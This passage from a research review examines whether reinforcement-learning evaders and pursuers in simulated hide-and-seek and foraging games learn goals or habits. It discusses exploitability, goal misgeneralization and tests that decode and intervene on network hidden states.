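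Stronger agents can have the same problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports adversaries that lost to most amateurs but beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than human professionals. Humanoid wrestling and Go do not involve hiding, but the victims learned by the same general method as many trained evaders, and years of self-play had not exposed these weaknesses.

### Pursuit on maps with known solutions

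Exploitability is easiest to judge when researchers can calculate perfect play. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for pursuit on graphs, which are points joined by lines, like junctions joined by streets. All players can see each other, and they act at the same time, each moving to a neighbouring point or staying put. In the main tests, two pursuers win when either is next to the evader.

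Their algorithm works backwards from capture. It gives every position where the pursuers have already won the number 0, and then finds positions from which they can force a win in one step, in two steps, and so on. For any position that is not yet a capture,

D = 1 + min over the pursuers' moves, max over the evader's moves, of D at the next position.

D is the discrete-time counterpart of Isaacs's value function. The method finds an exact equilibrium if the game has one in which no player needs to randomise. On a map of 500 points, two pursuers and an evader can occupy 125 million combinations of positions, and the calculation takes about 10 seconds. Each extra pursuer multiplies the number of combinations by 500.

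Lu and colleagues then trained neural networks on 152 such maps. The learner played against the optimal opponent, and training also nudged it towards the optimal moves for its own side. They tested the networks on ten new maps, with 500 games of up to 128 steps on each. The first two columns of figures below show how often pursuers caught the optimal evader, and the last two show how many steps an evader lasted against optimal pursuers.

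| Map | Learned pursuers | Pursuers taking the shortest path | Optimal evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-by-10 grid | 100% | 100% | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| Times Square | 98% | 14% | 16.5 | 14.7 |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 2% | 25.6 | 20.0 |
| The Bund, Shanghai | 60% | 13% | 25.3 | 20.6 |
| Big Ben | 91% | 13% | 27.9 | 21.6 |

Across all ten maps, learned pursuers caught the optimal evader in 60 to 100% of games, and the learned evader lasted 77 to 97% as long as the optimal one. Pursuers that took the shortest path could follow the evader round a loop, like the Chasers that trailed a circling evader in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

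The learned pursuers caught the learned evader in every game on every map. But they failed against perfect evasion in four games out of ten on the Bund map. Testing the two only against each other would have made the pursuers seem flawless.

The study also shows that a trained opponent can fall short of a true best response. Lu and colleagues froze the learned evader and trained new pursuers against it on each test map for up to 20,000 episodes. A true best response would catch the evader at least as fast as the optimal pursuers do, but the new pursuers were slower on nine of the ten maps. At the Sydney Opera House, for example, they took 25.8 steps, while the optimal pursuers took 22.4. The gap was tiny on some maps, but relying on this standard test would have made the evader seem harder to catch than it was.

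This work shows that a network can come close to optimal evasion on maps it has never seen. It doesn't settle whether competition leads to equilibrium, because the learners trained against the solution and were guided by it. Lu and colleagues also report that their policies did much better than ones trained directly on the test maps with PSRO, a method that repeatedly adds best responses to a growing pool of strategies. That suggests it is considerably harder for learners to reach an equilibrium they haven't been shown, even with full information. Lu and colleagues leave games with limited sight, where hiders would need to randomise, to future research.

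### Who gives way

Training can also settle on an outcome that an observer would not expect. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) placed two agents at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid and had them cross to the opposite side. Each agent received a reward for arriving, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for a collision. Training did not settle on both agents swerving a little, even though their symmetrical positions might suggest that outcome.

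One agent learned to go straight across, and the other learned to step aside or wait. The roles depended on which agent happened to find the reward first. That agent then shortened its path, and the other had to learn to work around it.

The names in the title come from a model of animal conflict in which "hawks" fight and "doves" back down. Suppose an agent earns 10 for going straight when the other avoids, 8 whenever it avoids, and −90 in a collision. Each agent then does better by avoiding if the other goes straight (8 against −90) and by going straight if the other avoids (10 against 8). The game has two equilibria without randomness, one with each agent as the hawk. In a third, both go straight with probability (10 − 8)/(10 + 90), or 2%, and earn 8 on average. Reddi and Vinnicombe report only equilibria with one hawk and one dove, though they don't say how many times they repeated the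 training.

Unlike most pursuit games, this one isn't zero-sum, so agents from different equilibria can't always be paired. Lu and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game, a pursuer from one equilibrium and an evader from another still form an equilibrium. In this game, two hawks from separate training runs would collide. Hahn and colleagues' flocking prey also had more than one equilibrium. In such games, chance events early in training may determine the outcome, so an agent that always gives way after one run could have become the hawk in another.

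### How exploitable are the hide-and-seek agents?

Baker and colleagues' results look more like progress than a cycle. Each new stage exposed a weakness in the previous strategy, and the researchers report no return to an earlier stage. A tournament between saved policies from all six stages would test this properly, because late seekers might have forgotten how to chase a hider in the open, just as the robot predators forgot about walls.

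Both sides were still learning, so their scores don't measure how badly the final hiders would do against a new opponent trained to beat them (their exploitability). The game is far too large to solve exactly, and its value is unknown. A researcher could still freeze the final hiders, train new seekers against them and measure how far the hiders' reward falls.

Such a test would have to run for a long time. The original seekers needed 75 million episodes to get past the first forts and far more to discover surfing, so anyone who stopped the test after 50 million could easily have concluded that either defence was secure.

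The trick that beat the humanoid runner may be less useful here. Seekers can't move while the hiders build, and hiders inside a closed fort can't see the seekers, so a seeker can rarely mislead hiders by its appearance. A new seeker seems more likely to win by finding another way into the fort, perhaps through another flaw in the simulated physics.

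## Does the behaviour hold when the situation changes?

A trained hider that keeps hiding in familiar games could be pursuing a goal or repeating a learned response. Researchers can change the game after training to see how the hider behaves, but with many of these changes it would behave the same way under either explanation.

### A new layout, a new opponent or a broken link

If a researcher moves the walls, standing behind one still conceals the hider, so both readings predict that the hider will go to a wall. Lu and colleagues' evaders kept most of their skill on street maps they had never seen, so they had learned more than a set of routes, but this result also fits both readings.

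Failure on a new layout is also hard to interpret. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had learned to find its way around a simulated landscape. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It could no longer connect what it saw with how to move, so they could not learn from the test what it had been trying to do. Baker and colleagues' hiders, which were slow to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder, may also have lacked a skill rather than a goal.

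Testing an agent against a new opponent also makes it hard to tell whether the agent has learned a goal or a habit. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) tests foraging agents against rivals they did not meet in training, in mazes where an agent sees only two or five cells around it. An agent that does badly there may have misjudged where its rival was going. Food is still worth collecting, so an agent with the goal of getting food would make much the same moves as one with a habit of approaching it.

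To distinguish goal-directed behaviour from a learned response, a test has to break the link between the behaviour and its payoff. Devaluation does this by making the outcome worthless, and a transparent wall does it by making hiding fail. A goal-directed agent should then do something else, while a learned response should persist. The test also requires that the agent can detect the change and has the skill to act differently. Li and colleagues' flocking prey, for example, may not have recognised that the predators were gone.

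### Prey that meet a predator for the first time

Olmez, Birks and Heppenstall (2022), in *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM*, introduced a predator to prey that had trained without one. (An ABM, or agent-based model, simulates a system through the actions of its individual members.) They built a walled arena in the Unity game engine, with barriers that blocked sight and movement. Prey earned 1 point for touching a good object, lost 0.2 for touching a bad one and lost 1 when the predator caught them. They earned no points for hiding itself, so any hiding was a means to a better score.

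The predator didn't learn. It wandered at random and chased any prey that entered its 80-degree field of view. The prey learned with PPO, the algorithm Baker and colleagues used, but the prey's network had no memory.

The researchers trained two networks for a million steps each, one without the predator and one with it. They then ran 50 tests in each of three conditions. The score in the last row combines the other three, using the same weights as the reward.

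| Average per test | Trained and tested without predator | Trained and tested with predator | Trained without, tested with predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good objects | 1,455 | 779 | 1,477 |
| Bad objects | 491 | 707 | 505 |
| Captures | 0 | 73 | 102 |
| Score | 1,357 | 565 | 1,274 |

When the predator was present, prey that had never met it scored more than twice as much as prey that had trained with it. Olmez and colleagues suggest that the trained prey had learned to avoid the predator at the expense of foraging.

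That can be only part of the explanation. The experienced prey avoided 29 captures, saving 29 points, but collected 697 fewer good objects. They also touched 202 more bad ones, which caution about a predator doesn't explain. They were caught more often relative to the food they collected, with 93 captures per 1,000 good objects compared with 69 for the inexperienced prey. The experienced prey may have learned the task less well, perhaps because the predator made their rewards noisier during training. Each condition also depends on a single trained network, so the 50 tests can't show how much of the difference was due to chance in training.

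Even perfectly trained prey would have had little reason to hide in this game. Being captured reduced a prey's reward by no more than missing one good object did, so by Brown's rule, prey should have given up very little food to avoid capture.

The inexperienced prey kept 94% of the score they had earned without the predator, but they seem to have carried on foraging as if it weren't there. They collected almost the same numbers of good and bad objects as before, and their score fell mainly because the predator kept catching them. Olmez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents can perform relatively well in conditions they never trained for, and Olmez's doctoral thesis later describes agents in this kind of model as adapting effectively to novel situations.

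The study did not run the reverse test, which would remove the predator after the prey had trained with it. If the prey had still avoided the places the predator used to patrol, that would have suggested a habit tied to those places. If they had spread out, both readings would remain possible, because the prey could have learned a response triggered by seeing the predator.

### How the researchers identified hiding

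Olmez and colleagues recorded the tests and looked for encounters between the predator and the prey. They went through each encounter frame by frame until the prey had moved away and resumed foraging, then compared what they saw with the scores and maps of where the agents had been.

The researchers labelled one case "hiding" because a prey moved to the far side of the nearest barrier after the predator came into view, and stopped with its back to the wall. They took this as a sign that prey had learned the predator can't see through obstacles. They used "evading" for a prey that slipped past the predator with a barrier between them, and for another that dodged so that the predator ran into a barrier. They labelled two prey that fled in opposite directions cooperative, though they say this may have been a coincidence.

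These examples show that the movements occurred, but not how often. The researchers don't report how many encounters ended behind a barrier, or how often prey moving at random would have ended up there.

The hiding example also came from a third network, trained with the predator for only 580,000 steps. Its prey collected an average of 327 good objects and 320 bad ones. If the two kinds were about equally common, these prey had barely learned to tell them apart, which weakens the case that they understood the predator's line of sight.

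Once a barrier stood between them, the prey could no longer see the predator, and its network had no memory. Unless the network received several recent observations at once, it had no information that the predator was on the other side, so that can't be why the prey stayed there. A response such as "when the predator is in view, go round the nearest barrier" could explain the whole episode.

### Hiding without experience of a predator

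Olmez and colleagues report no hiding by prey trained without a predator. These prey moved in circles until they came near a good object, so the researchers labelled their behaviour "circling". The researchers also say that circling appeared in no other condition, although the same network seems to have controlled the prey in the tests without a predator. The prey collected very similar numbers of objects in both conditions, so they probably moved in much the same way, and the reported difference may come from what the observers noticed.

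If inexperienced prey did end up behind barriers, chance would be the simplest explanation, since prey looking for food pass behind barriers anyway. To test this, researchers could start the same prey from the same positions with and without the predator and compare how long it spends out of the predator's view.

If prey still spent more time behind barriers when the predator was there, their network might be responding to the predator as it did to something in training, such as a bad object or a wall. A network can also respond arbitrarily to an input it never received in training. A goal of avoiding capture would be the least likely explanation, because these prey had never lost reward by being captured and had not learned what the predator could see. They could not learn this during the test either, because their network was fixed.

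A young animal may hide from the first predator it meets because its ancestors' survival shaped its reactions. Kanagawa and Doya's prey similarly inherited a weight that made predators unpleasant to see, but these prey did not.

### When skill carries over and the goal doesn't

An agent can remain skilful in a new situation and still fail. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the agent appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training.

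*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

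The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

The agent might still have been going right for several reasons, such as to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The critic, which forecasts reward during training, forecast the most reward just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The trained policy was therefore not acting on the critic's forecasts, even though those forecasts had shaped it.

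Another of their games is closer to instrumental hiding, because it involves collecting keys that are useful only for opening chests. The agent earned points for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless.

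Langosco and colleagues describe the agents as having learned the objective of collecting keys. But agents occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys they already held. That behaviour makes more sense if the agents had learned to approach anything that looked like a key.

### When the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues come closest to testing a trained evader with the threat removed. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14-by-14 grid earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster reaches it. The game starts with five monsters, which chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn no points. If a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear.

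The researchers trained some agents in games of 25 steps and others in games of 100 or 200 steps, and tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. Later, the agents have often destroyed every monster, so only apples are still worth collecting.

The agents trained on short games kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Those trained on 100-step games did almost as well as those trained on 200-step games, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The researchers ran training ten times for each game length, discarded the best and worst runs, and averaged the other eight.

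This test meets most of the requirements for telling the two readings apart. Shields were no longer useful, and the agents could see the whole grid and could still collect apples. That they kept collecting shields looks like a learned response, though only a partial one, because they did not prefer shields as strongly as they could have.

The goal reading also has an argument in its favour. Agents that had almost never seen a grid without monsters had little evidence that the monsters wouldn't return, and an agent that expected them back would have good reason to stock up on shields. Testing this would require teaching agents that monsters don't return once destroyed, without letting them practise choosing between shields and apples in a grid without monsters. The agents trained on longer games can't be used for this test, because they had already been rewarded for choosing apples when no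 monsters were left.

Another experiment from Shah and colleagues addresses part of this problem, because the agent could observe its own past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and had learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent kept following, even as the penalties accumulated. Following no longer brought rewards, and the agent could observe this, so the result favours the explanation that following was a learned response. But following had worked so well in training that the agent may never have learned to change course after a run of penalties.

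### A goal by one standard and a habit by another

Shah and colleagues would say that the agents in Monster Gridworld had the goal of collecting apples and shields. Their definition requires only that an agent's behaviour can be viewed as competently performing a task, so the agent need not represent a goal or desire anything.

Langosco and colleagues made a similar point using the calculation from *Agents and Devices*, which estimates the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent. In a small grid world, they generated the path of an agent that reliably travels to where its target used to be. The probability for this path was 0.9999, the same as for an agent that found the target wherever it was. It was about 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one path and moved randomly when it started elsewhere.

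A psychologist could also describe the misdirected agent as acting out of habit, because it keeps going to the old place after the target has moved. Both descriptions fit, since the agent can adapt its route but goes to the same place whether or not that is worthwhile. Similarly, a hider that could get behind a glass wall from any starting point would be skilled at getting behind walls but insensitive to whether they concealed it.

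### Preferences left over from earlier training

More recent work has tried to predict what agents will pursue outside training. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned two, one after the other. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 games per pair, and counted how often it reached each object first.

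They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. An agent with inconsistent preferences would break this pattern. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict the more popular object in the remaining pairs, and were correct for 89.73% of them.

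Such consistent preferences make it useful to describe the agents as having goals, but they could also be a set of learned responses, with each colour and shape attracting an agent with a certain strength. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes colour mattered more. Agents that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Guessing from the reward alone which feature an agent will follow is therefore risky.

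Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target didn't have. Prey that first learned to hide and then trained in a world without predators might likewise keep a preference for cover, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### The missing test of trained evaders

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained an agent to evade and then removed the threat, changed what conceals the agent or changed the reward for hiding. A few come close. Simmons-Edler and colleagues ran a version of ForageWorld in which agents could no longer injure predators. The agents moved in similar ways and survived for about as long, which suggests that they relied on avoiding predators rather than fighting them. But avoidance still benefited the agents, so the change doesn't test whether they would have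 kept avoiding predators without that benefit. Kanagawa and Doya replaced predators with pits, but their prey evolved with the pits from the start.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reuses a maze task from Langosco and colleagues, in which a mouse learns to find cheese that is always in or near one corner. The maze contains no predator, so this work doesn't test whether evasion holds when the situation changes either.

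*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to run a devaluation test on a trained agent. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Telling it requires an agent that understands language, such as the one in *AgentGarten*, so an ordinary evader would need the separate phase. The paper also warns that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little about how it chose, and the experimenter also has to intervene on the agent itself.

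## What do the trained networks represent?

Behavioural tests, such as turning a wall to glass, show whether an agent acts differently, but not what information it relies on. Researchers can also record every value inside a simulated agent's network as it plays. If the network of an evader behind a wall contains a forecast of where the pursuer will come round, the evader may be acting on that forecast. A learned response is the better explanation if the network contains only the direction in which the pursuer last appeared.

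### Reading a network's hidden state

A network's hidden state is the list of values that its internal units take at a given moment. To find out what it contains, researchers use decoding. They record many hidden states together with a quantity from the game, such as the distance to the pursuer, and fit a simple model that estimates the quantity from the hidden state. A linear decoder has the form

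estimate = Ah + b,

where h is the hidden state, and fitting chooses the weights A and the constant b that keep the errors small. If the estimates are also accurate on data left out of the fitting, the quantity is readable from the network.

But an agent needn't use everything that a decoder can read. Suppose a small network has a "distance" unit and a "side" unit, which is 1 when the pursuer is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. The agent moves right when the side unit is 1 and left when it is 0. A decoder could read the pursuer's distance perfectly, yet no action depends on it. Researchers have to intervene on the units to discover this. Fixing the distance unit at zero doesn't change how the agent moves, but flipping the side unit makes it run towards the pursuer. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had a similar gap between information and action, since it ran straight through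 a wall even though its critic forecast the most reward just before the wall.

A linear model can decode some quantities even from an untrained network, because random weights still pass on much of the input. A fair test therefore compares trained networks with untrained ones. Failure to decode a quantity is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it, since the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear model can't read.

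### Hiders and their own visibility

In *Visual hide and seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) used decoding to test whether a hider's network contains information about whether the seeker can see it. The hider moved around a square arena with obstacles and saw only camera images from its own viewpoint. The scripted seeker headed for the hider while the hider was in view, then for the hider's last known position, and otherwise patrolled. The hider earned 0.001 for each step it survived and lost 1 when caught, so in most versions of the game hiding was useful only because it helped the hider survive. In two versions, the hider also gained 0.001 for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost 0.001 for each step in view.

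The table orders seven hiders by how long they survived. The last two columns show how often a decoder correctly predicted whether the seeker could see the hider.

| Hider | Average survival (of 1,000 steps) | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 526 | 78% | 60% |
| Standard | 500 | 75% | 64% |
| Faster, rewarded for being unseen | 406 | 63% | 60% |
| Random maps and random seeker | 291 | 95% | 71% |
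| Random seeker | 277 | 95% | 65% |
| Rewarded for being unseen | 236 | 95% | 66% |
| Slower | 73 | 81% | 69% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate disadvantage leads agents to learn more about the scene. They argue that a strong agent can just react and run, while a very weak one never learns to survive. The three hiders with the highest accuracies did have middling survival times, but they were no slower than the standard hider. Two of them faced a less predictable game, and the third earned points for what the decoder was measuring.

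The effect of speed itself is inconsistent. With the ordinary reward, making the hider faster raised the accuracy slightly, from 75% to 78%. With the extra reward for being unseen, it lowered the accuracy from 95% to 63%. The researchers trained only one policy for each version, so chance could account for some of these differences.

Surprisingly, the hider with the lowest accuracy often watched the seeker from behind, outside the seeker's field of view, as an agent that tracks its own visibility might. The decoder used features from the middle of the network, so it may have missed information in a later layer. Or the hider may have followed a rule such as "stay behind the seeker", which doesn't require a separate signal for being seen.

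The slower hider, which couldn't outrun the seeker, spent more time than an untrained one in places where neither could see the other and an obstacle was in view. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the hider using the environment to make up for its lack of speed. If so, the hider learned to conceal itself without being rewarded for it, but this helped only a little. The hider lasted 73 steps on average, against 46 for an untrained one, and survived to the end of about 1% of games. In one game the researchers describe, it survived by finding a design flaw in the arena and staying there. The hider had no memory, so once the seeker was out of view, its network held no record of where the seeker had gone.

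### Memory and patch choice in ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave the agents in ForageWorld a memory in the form of a recurrent network with 512 units, whose values carry over from one step to the next. The agents had no world model for simulating possible moves. They trained for 3 billion steps on a survival reward.

In an unfamiliar arena, trained agents first made widening loops around their starting point. Later they returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. Agents without a recurrent network got trapped in small loops and survived for much less time. This comparison is good evidence that the trained agents rely on memory, though it doesn't show what they remember.

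To find out what guided the return trips, the researchers analysed 7,978 decisions by five agents. They placed each decision 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch, and used logistic regression to estimate how the agent's history at a patch affected its odds of choosing that patch. The table shows their main coefficients as changes in the odds of a return. Each row describes a rise of one standard deviation, assuming the researchers put the variables on a common scale, as the similar standard errors suggest.

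| History of the patch | Change in the odds of a return |
|---|---|
| More cows seen there | +70% |
| Longer since the last visit | −45% |
| Larger errors in the agent's estimate of its own position | +10% |
| More predator encounters | −9% |
| More eating there before | −8% |
| More drinking | no significant effect |

Agents were less likely to return to places where they had met more predators, as ecologists' idea of a "landscape of fear" would suggest. The effect is statistically clear but small compared with the effect of food. The regression as a whole also predicts little. Its reported fit implies that it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

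The regression also leaves out how far away each patch was. A patch that the agent visited recently is probably nearby, so the apparent preference for recent patches could be a preference for close ones. Distance could also explain the effect of predators, because an agent that runs from a predator ends up farther from the patch and may then eat somewhere closer without having stored anything about the danger. Adding distance to the regression would help separate these explanations.

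The agents survived when they couldn't injure predators, which suggests that they rely on avoidance. They could be running whenever a predator appears, remembering dangerous places, or both. The small effect in the regression is the only evidence here that they remember dangerous places.

### How far ahead the network can be read

Simmons-Edler and colleagues next tried to decode an agent's past and future positions, fitting linear decoders to the first 75% of each episode and testing them on the rest. The decoders could recover the agent's position relative to its starting point more accurately than the baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. They could not recover positions relative to the agent's own body. The agents ate about once every 95 steps, so 100 steps is roughly the time between meals.

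The baseline was the agent's average displacement, which seems to be about the error one would make by guessing that the agent stays where it is. An agent that wanders around its starting point makes this easy to beat. Suppose its position along one axis has a standard deviation of 20 cells, and positions 50 steps apart have a correlation of 0.5. Guessing that the agent stays put then gives a typical error of

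20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 20 cells.

Guessing that it will be half as far from its starting point as it is now gives

20 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 17.3 cells.

A decoder that uses only the agent's current position could therefore beat the baseline, even if the network encoded nothing about where the agent was going. The same calculation applies to past positions, which might explain why past and future positions could be decoded over similar ranges. ForageWorld agents do return to their starting point periodically, and the walls limit how far they can drift.

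Current position alone probably doesn't explain these results, because the decoders for past and future relied on increasingly different units at longer intervals. Direction of travel could account for the difference, since an agent heading north was usually farther south before and will usually be farther north soon. To show that the hidden state contains a plan, a decoder using it would have to outperform one given the agent's current position, heading and view.

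The position signal also depended on a training task added to the survival reward, in which the network had to output its position relative to its starting point. When the researchers removed this task, decoding of position fell to chance. The paper's statement that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics" therefore doesn't apply to the position signal.

Agents that trained without the extra task moved in much the same way but performed worse in large arenas. The researchers attribute this to the missing position signal, which is plausible, but the extra task could also have improved learning in other ways. They never altered the position signal in a trained agent to see whether the agent would go to the wrong place.

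The agents' paths, which include exploration followed by direct trips to useful places, can fairly be called "planning-like", but the evidence doesn't establish a capacity for planning. Mugan and MacIver's planners compared possible moves by simulating their results, and nothing in the ForageWorld analysis shows that the network compares alternatives. A hungry agent could remember where it last saw cows and go there. Its hidden state would then predict its future position because the destination was already in memory.

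### Predators that ambush by simple rules

Behaviour that looks like planning can also come from agents with no memory. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained one to three predators and a single prey in an open arena. Each agent had its own network, which received every agent's current position and velocity and produced an action. The networks had no memory, no model of the other agents and no way to simulate future moves.

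When the predators were at least as quick as the prey, a lone predator nearly always caught it. A lone predator with 80% of the prey's acceleration rarely did, and working together began to help. Two slow predators both chased the prey when each was rewarded only for its own captures. When they shared the reward, one chased while the other tended to wait in particular parts of the arena. A map of where the chaser spent its time correlated with a map of the prey's positions at 0.65, compared with 0.01 for the other predator.

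As with the hiders' forts, training could explain why that second predator seems to anticipate where its partner will drive the prey. If prey under pursuit often pass a certain spot, training reinforces going there whenever the partner is chasing, so the predator could learn to do this without predicting the prey's path.

Tsutsui and colleagues tested this idea by writing rules by hand for a pair of predators. Each predator checks whether it or its partner is closer to the prey, compares a distance with a threshold, and selects a routine such as chasing, taking a shortcut or waiting in ambush. The researchers report that these predators behaved much like the trained ones. However, the researchers took the ambush points from the trained agents' behaviour. The rules therefore show that a predator can carry out this strategy without forecasting, but not that simple rules would have led it to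 those points.

The researchers also examined the networks' hidden states using t-SNE, which places similar states close together on a flat map, and coloured each point by the predators' distances from the prey. With a shared reward, the colours separated clearly, which suggests that the networks organise situations by distance. The networks did not receive the partner's distance from the prey directly, but they could work it out from the positions. The map does not measure accuracy on new data, and the researchers did not alter the distance information to see whether the roles changed, so it is unclear whether the trained networks use the rules that imitate them.

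Ten people then controlled the prey with a joystick. They put the predators in situations quite unlike those in training, yet groups of two or three still hunted well. A lone predator sometimes behaved oddly, such as by staying in one place. A mapping from positions to actions can therefore work against new opponents, at least when the predators can see the whole arena.

### A pursuer that cuts corners

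A recurrent network can learn to anticipate a target's movement if doing so improves its result. Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to steer a pursuer towards a moving target in an arena one metre wide. They used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, as training directly reduced the distance between pursuer and target at the end of each trial. The target did not try to evade the pursuer. It followed a smooth random path in 75% of trials and one of a few characteristic routes in the rest. The network received the starting positions of the pursuer and target, and then only the target's velocity.

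The researchers compared the network with a control that always headed for the target's current position at the speed the network had chosen. The figures are median distances from the target at the end of a trial.

| Target's path | Network | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.4 cm | 6.2 cm |
| Characteristic | 1.8 cm | 7.7 cm |

The network gained most where the target's route was predictable, and its paths were closer to the straight line from its start to the target's final position. In another arena, the target could leave on one side and reappear on the other. The network moved to the side where the target would reappear and waited there, as mice did in a matching experiment. A simple response to the target's current direction does not easily explain this behavior, because the network moved the opposite way.

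Whether the networks learned to anticipate the target depended on both the task and the network. When Redman and colleagues trained networks to stay close to the target throughout the trial, the networks followed it reactively. The researchers also varied the rank of the connections, which limits how many independent signals a network can maintain. Networks of every rank from 10 to 1,000 pursued well, but the low-rank ones mostly followed the target while the high-rank ones took shortcuts, so we can't infer a network's strategy from a good score.

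Unlike the other decoding studies, this experiment intervened on the network by removing units. About 36% of the units responded to the target's direction relative to the pursuer. Performance fell faster when the researchers removed the most strongly tuned of these than when they removed units at random. Removing the most weakly tuned units did less damage than random removal. The network therefore uses information about the target's relative position.

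However, a purely reactive pursuer needs that information too, and networks of all ranks had it. The absolute positions of pursuer and target, especially their future positions, were easier to decode from the anticipating networks than from the others. The more accurately a decoder could read these positions, the more the network tended to take shortcuts. Redman and colleagues did not remove or alter this position information, so their intervention supports only the part of the account that applies to both reactive and anticipating pursuers. They note that reversing the training objective would produce an evader, but that nobody knows whether it would learn to anticipate.

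### When forecasting a rival's destination helps

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* tests prediction by building a forecast into agents and then removing it. Two agents competed for seven pieces of food in an 11-by-11-cell maze, scoring 1 point per piece, so evenly matched agents would average 3.5. One type of learner had an extra network that produced a map of where its opponent was probably heading. The researchers trained this network with the opponent's actual destinations as labels, so the experiment can't show whether agents develop such forecasts by themselves.

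The table shows how many more pieces of food this learner collected than one without the forecast. For the last column, the researchers replaced the forecast with zeros after training. These results come from the more stable of two training methods, with three runs per condition.

| Opponent | Cells visible | With forecast | Forecast set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager from training | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
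| Unfamiliar forager | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Forager from training | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Unfamiliar forager | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The forecast helped most against foragers, whose destinations depend on the food. It helped little against the tracker, which always had the learner's position and raced to the food nearest to it. The researchers argue that the learner gains little from predicting an opponent whose goal concerns the learner itself. In a second maze with food packed close together, the advantage nearly disappeared whenever the ordinary learner trained successfully, because losing one piece mattered less when another was nearby.

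Setting the forecast to zero turned most of the advantages into deficits, so the trained policies clearly depended on that input. But an empty forecast is also an unfamiliar input, much like the zeros that stood for absent predators in Li and colleagues' flocking experiment, so some of the loss may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from missing information. Substituting a realistic forecast from a different game would be a better test.

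Memory could also explain part of the advantage, since the forecast summarised a history of observations that the ordinary learner lacked. When both learners started with a map of the likely positions of food and opponent, the advantage against the familiar forager, combined across both training methods, shrank from 0.96 to 0.04 with five cells visible, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with two. Knowing roughly where the opponent was could replace a forecast of its destination when the view was wide, but not when it was narrow.

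Unlike a forager, an evader does not have to infer that its pursuer is coming for it, but it may lack information about the pursuer's current position and route. The position module in La Gatta and colleagues' game supplied the pursuer's position, and evaders with the module survived far more often.

### Changing what an evader expects

The shortcuts reported by Redman and colleagues are the best evidence that a trained network can anticipate, and the opponent-modelling results show that a policy can come to rely on a forecast. Both results concern agents that chase or compete. The hand-written ambushers are evidence for simple rules instead, at least where every position is visible. For evaders, the findings don't strongly support either anticipation or simple rules. ForageWorld agents clearly need memory, but the future positions that can be read from their networks may reflect only where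 the agents are and which way they are moving.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by having a pursuer disappear behind the left end of a wall. Fast pursuers continue to the right end, while slow ones turn back and reappear on the left. When the evader has to move, the pursuer is out of sight, so the evader's view is the same in both cases. An evader that responds only to its present view would go the same way each time. One that goes left after a fast pursuer and right after a slow one must be using memory.

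Researchers could then fit a decoder for the side where the pursuer will reappear and change the hidden state so that the decoder gives the opposite answer. For a decoder with weights a, the smallest change that shifts its estimate by Δ is

new h = h + aΔ / |a|²,

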